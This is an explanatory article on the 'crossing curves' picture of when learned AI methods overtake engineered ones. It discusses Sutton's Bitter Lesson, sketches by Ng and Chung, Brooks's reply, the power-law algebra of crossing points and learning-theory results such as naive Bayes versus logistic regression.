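# Crossing performance curves as a model of when learned methods overtake engineered ones

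## What the crossing-curves picture claims

There are two broad ways to build a computer system for a hard task such as recognising speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather. An engineered method gets its decisive knowledge from its designers, who write down what they know about the task as rules, equations or a list of things to look for, and have the machine apply it. A learned method gets most of its knowledge from examples or experience, which a program uses to set the many adjustable numbers in a flexible mathematical model. In several fields of artificial intelligence (AI), learned methods have displaced engineered ones, and researchers often explain the change with a sketch of two curves that plot performance against computing power or data. The engineered method starts ahead but improves slowly, the learned method starts behind but improves faster, and the learned method takes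 over where the curves cross.

Image recognition is one example. A program that finds pedestrians in a photograph has to get from a grid of numbers to an answer, and for years researchers designed the intermediate steps themselves. One hand-designed feature, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides the picture into small cells and counts how many edges run in each direction within each cell, on the theory that outlines help identify objects. Deep neural networks, which are learned models built from many layers of simple arithmetic units, take in the raw pixels and learn their own features. Lance Martin, a software developer who wrote about this history in 2025, argues that the weakness of HOG and similar features was that they restricted a system to patterns somebody had anticipated. Once compute and data had grown, the networks did better. The older systems also involved some learning,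 since they usually applied a small fitted classifier to the hand-designed features, so "engineered" describes where most of their knowledge came from.

Data are the examples a model learns from. Error measures how far a system's answers are from the right ones, for instance the share of photographs it labels wrongly. A learning curve plots a method's expected error on new cases against the number of training examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations. Training compute is used once, to fit a model. Thompson and colleagues explain in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that for deep networks it grows with the number of adjustable values multiplied by the number of examples. Running compute is used each time the system runs. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move may need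 no training compute but a great deal of running compute.

Anyone who draws the two curves commits to four claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. The learned method starts behind. With little compute or data it does worse, because it still has to discover what the engineers wrote in.
2. It improves faster, or it goes on improving after the engineered method has stopped. These are different conditions. A steeper slope can close the gap even if the engineered method never levels off, while a true plateau lets a slow but steady improver win, provided that its own limit is better.
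3. Both methods fit on one horizontal axis. This is less innocent than it looks, because a chess program that searches deeper spends running compute, a network that trains for longer spends training compute, and neither figure includes the engineers' hours.
4. The curves hold still while compute grows. If somebody finds a better algorithm for either method, its curve moves, and so does the crossing point, the amount of compute or data at which the two have equal error.

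### Sutton's argument from cheap computing

The text most often cited for the crossing-curves picture is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, though it contains no curves. Sutton drew on seventy years of AI history and argued from the price of computing. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but most researchers work as if the supply were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to get a better result. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and that the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up computation.

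The essay covers less of the crossing-curves picture than its reputation suggests. It describes the early lead of built-in knowledge and the plateau, but gives no slopes or dates. It tracks progress over calendar time, with compute rising in the background. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who published notes on the essay, complained that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which leaves a researcher with no idea what to work on for the next decade.

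It is also unclear whether the research or the programs level off. Most of Sutton's reasons concern researchers. He granted that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but said that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time lost to the other and people become attached to their approach. Only one of his reasons concerns the programs themselves. He said that knowledge-heavy methods grow complicated in ways that make them worse at using more computation. A line of research can stall for years even though each program it produced would still do better on a faster machine. The crossing-curves picture requires the programs to stall, or at least to gain more slowly than their rivals.

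Sutton contrasted methods that depend on human knowledge with general methods that can use any amount of computation. He counted both learning and search, the systematic examination of possible moves or solutions, as general, so his contrast also doesn't match the one between engineered and learned methods. His first example is IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. Sutton noted that learning played no big role in it.

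Deep Blue contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), listed a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success, along with special search chips and parallel hardware. According to Nielsen, the machine examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for standing on a file behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and the builders thought it was critical to the second game of the 1997 match. So in that match one engineered method overtook others, and compute used during play made the difference.

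The essay's other examples fit the picture better, though not equally well. In speech recognition, statistical models with fitted probabilities beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Computer vision followed the same pattern as the HOG example. In Go, the winning programs combined search with learning from self-play. In chess, a learned program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, did eventually become champion, starting from only the rules and learning by self-play. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but says he has no evidence for this. If he is right, a crossing did happen in chess within the next two decades, but it is not the event that Sutton's essay describes.

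### The drawings by Ng and Chung

The sketch is usually credited to Andrew Ng, who drew it in his 2016 talk *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning* while leading AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He put the amount of data on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one. The curve for "traditional" algorithms rises and then flattens. A small neural network does somewhat better, a medium one better still, and a large one keeps improving as the data grows. According to Ng, the internet and mobile phones moved society to the right along the data axis, to where large networks perform best.

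Two details tend to drop out when others redraw it. The flattening curve belongs to older learning algorithms, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, which are themselves fitted to data and which practitioners fed with hand-designed features. And Ng did not claim that neural networks start behind. Somebody in the audience of such talks usually asks about the left end of the plot, and his answer was that the order there is not well defined: whoever is more motivated to engineer good features may win. This is a weaker claim than a reliable early lead for the engineered method, and probably a more accurate one. (Thompson and colleagues later built a simulation that generalises the sketch.)

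In the same talk, Ng gave an example from the left end of the plot, where data is scarce. Doctors estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. An engineered pipeline finds the bones, measures their lengths and converts the lengths to an age with a simple formula or table. A network could in principle estimate the age directly from the image, but there were too few X-rays with known ages to train it well. Ng advised using deep learning to find the bones and keeping the human knowledge for the rest. The plot has one curve for learned methods and one for engineered methods, so a mixed system like this has no obvious place on it.

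In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 guest lecture, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, put compute on the axis instead of data. He started from Sutton's price argument and said that the same money buys about ten times more compute every five years. He then drew curves for two methods, one with more "structure" than the other. By structure he meant modelling assumptions or inductive biases, which are whatever a method assumes before it sees data. The more structured method does better at low compute and then levels off, while the less structured one barely works at first but later passes it. A third curve, for a method with even less structure, takes off later still.

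The third curve matters in practice because the most general method may not work at all with today's compute. Chung said that it would therefore be a mistake for everyone to adopt that method at once. He advised researchers to add the structure needed at their current level of compute and remember to remove it later. He thought they were bad at removing it, because clever additions are easier to publish than deletions. His examples were variants of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The design of BERT, a popular variant from 2018, dropped text generation to focus on classification. This brought quick gains on the benchmarks of the day but, in Chung's judgement, little of long-term use.

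Chung's version comes closest to asserting all four claims together. It is a rough sketch, as he more or less admitted. The vertical axis is performance "of some kind", there are no measured points, and he warned his listeners that the talk was strongly opinionated. He compares two kinds of learned method, transformers with more built-in structure and transformers with less. He also listed better algorithms, alongside more compute, among the reasons for removing structure, which concedes that the curves themselves shift over time.

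By 2025 the diagram was being used as engineering advice. Martin applied it to his program that researches a question on the web and writes a report. His first version, from 2024, was a fixed workflow in which one call to a language model split the request into report sections, and parallel workers researched and wrote them. He had avoided letting the model choose and call software tools because models did this unreliably at the time. Models improved at this within months, but his workflow could not take advantage of it. He rebuilt the program around agents, language models that decide their own next steps, but each agent still wrote its own section in parallel, so the reports were still disjointed. The design worked well only after he moved the writing to a single final step. It scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which placed it in the top ten.

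Martin's story about leftover structure is useful, but it provides little evidence about performance curves. He gives no scores for the earlier designs. His horizontal axis is also new, because it tracks the quality of models that other companies trained. His own spending on compute has little effect on it.

### Brooks and the uncounted human work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, which Sutton did not count. The networks that succeeded at labelling images were convolutional, meaning that their designers had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the frame. Having a network learn this from scratch would take many times more computing. People also design the architecture and training procedure for each problem, assemble and label the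 data sets, and design chips to run the trained networks. Brooks mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, whereas a person knows that stop signs are red. He argued that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network how colour behaves under changing light builds in knowledge just as much as programming the rule would. He wanted comparisons to use the total cost of a solution, including electricity and people.

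His objection applies most strongly to the single compute axis. Two methods that use the same compute may have required very different amounts of skilled work, and plotting performance against total cost could move the crossing or remove it.

Sutton himself gave the best reply seven years later, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation. On this reading, human ingenuity is worth building in if it keeps helping as compute grows, however much of it there is. Convolution qualifies because one design decision applies to every object in every image, whereas a rule about the colour of stop signs helps only with stop signs. The original essay is less consistent. In it, Sutton approved of vision networks that keep only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but a few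 paragraphs later he listed symmetries among the things nobody should build in. Physicists have reason to resist that advice. Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, who uses machine learning in high-energy physics, as saying that some lattice field theory problems are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once the right symmetries are built into the network.

The reply works better for algorithms than for data, where Brooks's accounting complaint still applies almost in full. An architecture is mostly a one-time expense, but each new skill may need new examples from experts. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that AI companies pay doctors, PhDs and other specialists for questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists so that their reasoning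 could be turned into hand-written rules.

### Which curve language models are on

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an open question whether large language models are a case of his lesson, though many people treat them as its best confirmation. He said that they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from the text they learn from, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for such learning, given that reinforcement learning on top of one had already produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to finding out how the physical world behaves. He added that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle,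 but in practice it always had been.

Sutton has kept to this view, with some hedging about the outcome. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that at MIT he presented language models as both an example and a counterexample, and said of their being superseded that "we just have to see". In July he left his employer to found a company, Oak Lab, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, so he was not advising researchers to stay on one curve and wait for cheaper computing. In the Sequoia Capital interview he explained why language models are both an example and a counterexample: text from the internet first allowed enormous scaling, but because the internet is finite,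 it will eventually hold the models back, though he gave no date for this, as in 2019.

A language model is a learned method if the test is whether fitting supplied most of its knowledge, but in Sutton's scheme it may turn out to be the knowledge-based method, with its plateau still to come. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, thinks the problem starts with Sutton's examples from games, where information is freely available. She argues that a system cannot avoid depending on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it has to model. Her point also affects what the horizontal axis can show. A program that learns Go by playing itself turns compute into data, so one axis can represent both. To the extent that a language model needs text or worked answers from people, more compute does not supply them, and plotting performance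 against compute alone means assuming that people will provide them.

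## The algebra of two crossing curves

The sketches by Ng and Chung have no numbers on them. A simple way to supply some is to give each method a formula with three constants:

engineered error = F_E + A·C^(−a)

learned error = F_L + B·C^(−b)

C is the quantity on the horizontal axis, which for now is compute. F_E and F_L are the floors, the errors that the two methods approach as C grows but cannot go below. A and B set the heights of the curves and are the errors above the floors at C = 1. The exponents a and b are the slopes, which determine how quickly the reducible error (the part above the floor) shrinks. With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 100 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, halving it takes about a million times as much.

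This formula is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews decades of work on how error falls with the number of training examples. A power law plus a constant often fits well, but exponentials fit some problems better, and the review concludes that no single formula covers every case. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) equates the constant with approximation error and the falling term with estimation error. Approximation error remains because no setting of the model can represent the true relationship, while estimation error comes from having only a finite sample.

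Researchers usually draw such curves on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Subtracting the floor F_L from the error turns the learned curve into a straight line with slope −b, log(error − F_L) = log B − b·log C. Without the subtraction, the line flattens as it nears the floor. Nobody observes the floor directly, so it has to be estimated, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a wrong estimate distorts the fitted exponent.

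### Crossing by slope and crossing by floor

Suppose that both floors are zero. The curves meet where A·C^(−a) = B·C^(−b), which rearranges to C^(b−a) = B/A. The crossing point is therefore

C* = (B/A)^(1/(b−a)).

If B is larger than A, the learned method starts behind, and if b is larger than a, it catches up even if the engineered method keeps improving.

Now suppose instead that the engineered method is stuck at a constant error F, while the learned method still has no floor. The curves meet where F = B·C^(−b), so

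C* = (B/F)^(1/b).

To illustrate both cases, let A = 0.5, a = 0.05, B = 2 and b = 0.15, with error in arbitrary units. B/A is 4 and the slopes differ by 0.1, so the curves cross at a compute of 4^10 = 2^20, or about a million, where both errors are 0.25. If the engineered method were instead flat at F = 0.25, B/F would be 8, and 8^(1/0.15) is also 2^20, so the learned method would overtake it at the same compute and error.

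| Compute C | Engineered, still improving | Engineered, flat | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

An observer who sees only the crossing cannot tell whether the engineered method is still improving or flat. Running it on a much larger machine would settle the question, because its error would fall only if it were still improving. After the crossing, at a compute of 2^30, an improving engineered method can match the learned one by using about a million times as much compute, which is impractical but possible in principle, whereas a flat method cannot match it with any amount of compute.

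The compute-equivalent gain measures this lead as the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of scale, because a single multiplier holds at every scale only if the slopes match. In the slope example, the learned method's gain is 1 at the crossing and about 100 when the engineered method uses a compute of 2^30. In the floor example, the gain has no finite value beyond the crossing.

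When two curves differ only slightly in slope, the lead grows slowly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard language model with one that gains parameters during training. The fitted curves give the growing model a 1.6-fold compute advantage at 10^20 operations, the upper end of the range used for fitting, and a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 if the same trends hold.

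### How far small errors move the crossing

The slope formula raises B/A to the power 1/(b−a), which is 10 in the example. A small shift in either curve therefore moves the crossing point a long way, as with any two lines that meet at a shallow angle. The floor formula is also sensitive, but less so, because its power is 1/b, or about 6.7.

| Change to the learned method | Effect on the slope crossing | Effect on the floor crossing |
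|---|---|---|
| b falls from 0.15 to 0.12, error at C = 1 unchanged | about 380 times later | 32 times later |
| B halves | 1,024 times earlier | about 100 times earlier |
| Tenfold compute-equivalent gain | about 32 times earlier | 10 times earlier |

"Later" and "earlier" refer here to the amount of compute. In the last row, a tenfold saving brings the slope crossing forward by a factor of more than ten. The saving shifts the whole learned curve left by a factor of ten, and because the engineered method has a higher error at smaller compute, the learned method can match it at an error above 0.25. The general factor is 10^(b/(b−a)), which is exactly ten when the engineered curve is flat, because the error to match is then the same at any compute.

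That row also assumes that the better algorithm does not change the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its main estimates of algorithmic progress, but notes that progress might change the slope instead. The gain from a new algorithm would then depend on the training budget.

The 380-fold figure depends on holding the error fixed at C = 1, far less compute than a researcher would ever measure. If the learned method's error is known at a compute of 2^10 instead, and only the slope beyond that point is in doubt, the same drop from 0.15 to 0.12 delays the crossing about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar dependence in real data. They fitted curves to small language models and extrapolated them to estimate how much more efficient training had become by 2023, with a central estimate of 3,360-fold. When they varied the difference between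 two fitted slopes by 25% either way, holding the error fixed at 10^16 operations, where their fits began, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the height constants held fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Even the first range spans a factor of more than 70, and it is the fairer one because the second also changes the errors they had measured.

Their fits for the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one piece at a time, also yield a crossing point. With a shared floor of 1.9, the LSTM has a fitted height of 39.7 and a slope of 0.067, and the transformer has a height of 86.2 and a slope of 0.093. The transformer was ahead everywhere they fitted the curves, even though a larger height constant and a steeper slope are the pattern of a method that starts behind and catches up. The slope formula puts the crossing near 10^13 operations,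 about a thousand times below the start of the fits, so the transformer's early deficit exists only in the extrapolation. A larger height constant is therefore poor evidence that a method started behind.

### From compute to a date

If available compute grows by a factor g each year from its present level C_now, it reaches the crossing after t* years, where C_now·g^t* = C*. Solving for the time gives

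t* = ln(C*/C_now)/ln(g).

Suppose the learned method in the example has reached a compute of 2^10, so it needs 1,024 times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows five times a year, and at that rate the wait is 4.3 years. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, which gives 7.6 years. Chung's rule of thumb, that the same money buys ten times more compute every five years, gives 15 years.

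The choice of g therefore depends on whose compute is being modeled. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and less of it to better hardware. A company that keeps raising its budget may reach a crossing in a few years, whereas a university group with a fixed grant has to wait for compute prices to fall. Using the frontier rate for a field in which nobody spends like a frontier laboratory would place the crossing much too early.

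The crossing date depends on the logarithm of C*, so errors in C* have a smaller effect on the date. The 380-fold increase in C* from a slightly lower slope delays the crossing by 3.7 years if compute grows fivefold a year, and by about 13 years on a fixed budget. Either delay is enough to ruin a plan, so a single date is of little use without an interval.

### Parallel curves and second crossings

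If the slopes and floors are equal, the lines are parallel on a log-log plot and never cross. One method stays ahead by the same factor however much compute is added. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked four design changes made since 2017. The slopes were 0.093 and 0.089, which they treated as practically the same.

The slope formula puts the crossing of those two fits at about 10^15 operations, but a crossing calculated from nearly parallel lines is unreliable. The published slopes are rounded to three decimal places, so the true difference between them could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.005. A difference of 0.003 puts the crossing at about 10^20 operations, and a difference of 0.005 puts it at about 10^12.

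Two curves with equal slopes can still cross if their floors differ. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared two learned methods for connecting images with text. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write captions. CLIP did better at low compute and MaMMUT at high compute, with the crossing between 10^19 and 10^20 operations on all three training datasets. For labelling photographs from the ImageNet benchmark, the fitted slopes were almost identical, 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT, but the floors were 0.111 and 0.076. The crossing was due almost entirely to MaMMUT's lower floor. With equal floors, reaching a crossing would have taken at least a hundred million times more compute.

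Curves with floors can also cross twice. If the learned method is steeper and its floor is no higher than the engineered method's, the curves cross exactly once. If its floor is higher, it may take the lead and later lose it. For instance, if the learned method in the slope example has a floor of 0.05 and the engineered method has none, the learned method takes the lead at about 14 million and loses it at about 4×10^19. With a floor above roughly 0.096, it never leads.

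Nezhurina and colleagues' data hint at such a second crossing, but it is probably false. They repeated the comparison with a constant learning rate, meaning that the size of training adjustments did not shrink over time. MaMMUT then had a much steeper slope (0.379 against 0.168) but a higher floor (0.198 against 0.121). The curves cross in the same place as before, and by the fitted formulas CLIP would overtake MaMMUT again near 8×10^21 operations, beyond the range of the experiments. The other set of runs put the two floors in the opposite order, so this second crossing is more likely an accident of curve fitting than a prediction. The first crossing is much more certain because there are measurements on both sides of it. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that exponents alone cannot rank methods whose curves have floors.

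Viering and Loog point out that the area under a learning curve, a popular single-number summary, cannot show whether two curves cross.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

So far both methods have shared one horizontal axis. Novikov argues that calling a learning curve exponential or a power law means little without saying what it is a function of, since researchers use "learning curve" for error against examples, against training steps and against total resources. Saying that two curves cross likewise means little without naming the axis.

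The performance curve of a chess program like Deep Blue is flat when plotted against training compute, so any learned rival that overtakes it will seem to have beaten a method that had plateaued. This plateau results from the choice of axis, since the same program improves when it uses more running compute to search more positions.

Adding training and running compute together helps, but the answer then depends on how many times the trained network is used, as Zhao notes. If a network takes 10^20 operations to train and 10^12 per run, and an engineered program of equal quality takes 10^15 per run, the network uses more total compute for roughly the first 100,000 runs and less after that. Weather forecasting is a real example of this mismatch.

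Changing the axis from compute to data changes the slopes. Suppose a model's error has one term that falls with the number of parameters, with exponent α, and another that falls with the number of training examples, with exponent β. Novikov derives that if a developer divides a compute budget optimally between the two, the error above the floor falls with compute at the exponent αβ/(α+β), which is smaller than either α or β. For the constants that Gundlach and colleagues take from an earlier study of language models, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent on the compute axis is about 0.15. This is lower than the data exponent because ten times the compute allows only about 3.5 times the data, with the rest going into a larger model. The difference b − a is therefore meaningless if one slope is measured against compute and the other against data. Even a nominally shared axis can mislead, since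 the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) warns that how a study defines model size, data or compute can alter its results.

Measuring scale in money includes the costs that Brooks complained about. If collecting and labelling examples doubles the learned method's cost at every scale, each unit of money buys half as much compute. In the slope example, this moves the crossing to about 2.8 times the original spending. A one-time payment to engineers, by contrast, matters a lot for a small project but hardly at all for a very large one.

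The clearest experimental case of an axis creating a crossing comes from a comparison of two kinds of language model. An autoregressive model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model fills in tokens hidden at random. In earlier studies, which used fresh text throughout, diffusion needed up to 16 times more compute to reach the same error. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, instead trained 100 models of each kind on repeated passes over a fixed amount of text. With 100 million tokens, diffusion's error after one pass was 10.65, against 7.07 for the autoregressive models. But the autoregressive models reached their best error, 3.71, after 50 passes and then got worse, while diffusion was still improving at 500 passes, when its error was 3.55.

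So diffusion eventually pulls ahead if the data is fixed, but stays behind if fresh data grows along with compute. The compute at the crossing grew as the amount of distinct text to the power 2.174, so doubling the text multiplies that compute by about 4.5. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also reports, from larger experiments, that the crossing came later with more distinct text and eventually moved out of the observed range.

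This crossing may not reflect a lasting difference between the two methods. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes diffusion's advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion when their training includes dropout (randomly switching off parts of the input or network) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values). Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried two forms of random masking on autoregressive models without success. But they nearly closed the gap by training an autoregressive model on 16 different orderings of the text, which suggests that the handicap came from always reading left to right.

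## Why learning theory predicts crossings

The power-law formula gives each method a floor and a slope, but it does not explain where these come from or which method should have the lower floor or the steeper slope. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well programs generalise from examples, offers a partial explanation. It readily predicts crossings, mostly because the restricted method levels off at its floor. It gives much less support to the idea that learned methods have steeper slopes.

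### Three sources of error

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, splits the gap between a fitted model and the best possible one into a sum of three errors. Two are already familiar. Approximation error depends on the family of prediction rules a method chooses from, such as all weighted sums of ten variables, and estimation error comes from having only a finite sample. The paper adds optimisation error, which arises if the computer stops before it finds the rule in the family that fits the sample best.

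A larger family has a lower approximation error but usually a higher estimation error, and it takes longer to fit. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping early saves time but increases the optimisation error.

Building knowledge into a method shrinks the family of functions it can learn. If the knowledge is exactly right, the method needs fewer examples and has no added error. If it is slightly wrong, the method has an approximation error that no amount of data will remove, which sets a floor on its total error. A program with no fitted parts is the extreme case. All of its error is approximation error, so its learning curve is flat from the start.

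Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of available examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, the computer has time to finish the optimisation, so only approximation and estimation error matter. Ng's hand X-ray problem is small-scale because a faster computer would not have produced more X-rays. Sutton's argument relies on cheap computing, so it applies directly only to large-scale problems.

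In large-scale problems, a worse optimiser can be the better learner. Ordinary gradient descent goes through all the examples before each adjustment to the model, while stochastic gradient descent adjusts it after every example. The stochastic version is poor at finding the exact best fit to a given sample, but it gets through more examples in the time allowed. In the least favourable case that Bottou and Bousquet analyse, halving the removable part of the error takes ordinary gradient descent about four times as long and stochastic gradient descent about twice as long, ignoring logarithmic factors. On a compute axis, the slope changes from 0.5 to 1 with no change in the model. These rates are guarantees, however, and the analysis holds the model family fixed and sets approximation error aside, so it cannot show when a larger family will overtake a smaller one.

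### Ten variables against a thousand

Ordinary regression makes the trade-off between approximation and estimation error easy to calculate. Suppose that an outcome is a weighted sum of 1,000 independent variables, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. The squares of the weights add up to 1. An engineer picks ten variables that account for 0.9 of this total and drops the other 990, so the restricted regression has a squared bias of 0.1. The full regression estimates all 1,000 weights and has no bias. (Thompson and colleagues' simulation also has ten important variables among a thousand.)

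Each weight that a regression has to estimate adds roughly 1/n to its squared error, where n is the number of examples. For samples much larger than 1,000, the errors above the noise are therefore approximately

restricted error = 0.1 + 10/n

full error = 1,000/n.

They are equal when 990/n = 0.1, which gives n = 9,900. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact formula for normally distributed variables, which gives a crossing at about 10,900. The rough version slightly underestimates the full regression's error because the sample at that point is only about ten times as large as the number of weights.

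The restricted method loses because its error soon consists almost entirely of a floor that more data cannot reduce. By n = 1,000 its error is 0.11, of which 0.10 is floor. Slow learning is not the cause, since the reducible part of both methods' errors falls as 1/n, a slope of 1, and the restricted method's reducible part is always about a hundred times smaller.

In general, the crossing comes near n = (d − s)/bias², where d and s are the numbers of variables in the full and restricted regressions and the noise variance is 1. Halving the squared bias only doubles the number of examples needed, whereas halving the height of one curve in the previous section's slope example moved the crossing by a factor of 1,024. If the dropped variables have no effect, the bias is zero and the full regression never catches up. An engineered method can therefore stay ahead indefinitely if its assumptions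 are true, and for a long time if they are nearly true.

### Guaranteed rates for flexible methods

Even the full regression assumes a weighted sum. A deep network can also represent curves and interactions between variables, and this freedom usually costs it speed. Statisticians describe the cost with the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee to reduce its error across a whole class of possible relationships, including the hardest ones. If the relationship has d inputs and smoothness β (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it before it becomes erratic), the standard minimax rate for squared error is

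n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Charles Stone proved this in 1982. The number of inputs appears in the denominator, so adding inputs flattens the slope. The table uses β = 2.

| Method and problem | Slope | Extra data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on a fixed list of variables | 1 | 2 times |
| Flexible method, 1 input | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| Flexible method, 10 inputs | 0.29 | 11 times |
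| Flexible method, 100 inputs | 0.04 | 67 million times |

In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) calls such rates "extremely slow" for the input sizes networks handle, and says even the huge samples common in these applications cannot make up for them.

Here the restricted method has the steeper curve until it reaches its floor, and the flexible method overtakes it only by continuing to improve after that. The usual sketch instead gives the learned method the steeper curve. Suppose a restricted method has settled at an error of 0.1, and a flexible method's error after n examples is exactly n to the power of minus its slope. With 10 inputs, the flexible method reaches 0.1 after about 3,000 examples. With 100 inputs it needs 10^26, which is too many for the crossing to happen in practice.

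Deep networks do better than this on images and text, which have far more than 100 inputs. The usual explanation is that real relationships are much simpler than the worst case. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, for example, a method that assumes this can achieve the one-input rate with any number of inputs. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) observes that a person has to impose this kind of structure before designing such a method, whereas a neural network can adapt to structure that nobody has specified.

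Schmidt-Hieber proved a version of this for relationships built up in stages, where each stage combines only a few quantities. The exponent in the rate for a suitable deep network then depends on how many quantities each stage combines, not on the total number of inputs. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, also consider that the inputs, and the quantities passed between stages, may lie close to surfaces with few dimensions. The rates they prove depend on those lower dimensions.

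Schmidt-Hieber's paper also contains the best theoretical case for a difference in slope, a proof that wavelet methods, which add up standard wave-like building blocks, cannot exploit the staged structure, so their error falls at a slower power of n than a deep network's. Both are flexible learned methods, though. The theorem also assumes a network with few non-zero parameters and training that nearly minimises the error on the sample, and Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether ordinary training achieves that. Separate theories address the slopes that large networks show in practice.

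### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Fifteen years before Ng's talk at Baidu, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) described a crossing between two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. To recognise junk email, naive Bayes would count how often each word occurs in junk and in other mail, then combine the counts as if words occurred independently of one another within each kind of mail. Logistic regression makes no such assumption and directly fits the weights that best separate the two kinds. Both methods learn from data, but people supply the independence assumption, so naive Bayes can stand in for the more engineered method.

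In the paper's main setting, both methods learn a weighted sum of the features and a cut-off. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best rule of this form, so naive Bayes cannot have a lower error. But naive Bayes may approach its own unlimited-data error with far fewer examples. With d features, logistic regression needs on the order of d examples, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log d. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the first requirement by a thousand but only doubles the second.

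The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each feature's frequencies separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so keeping all of them accurate takes only slightly more data than keeping one accurate. The result also requires that few cases fall so close to the cut-off that a small error would flip the prediction. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if most features carry some information about the class and the independence assumption is true, though weaker conditions can also suffice.

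They tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, and averaged the error at each sample size over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They considered the prediction well confirmed, apart from a few mostly small datasets on which logistic regression did not catch up. They did not count crossings, but Viering and Loog count seven among the 15 datasets.

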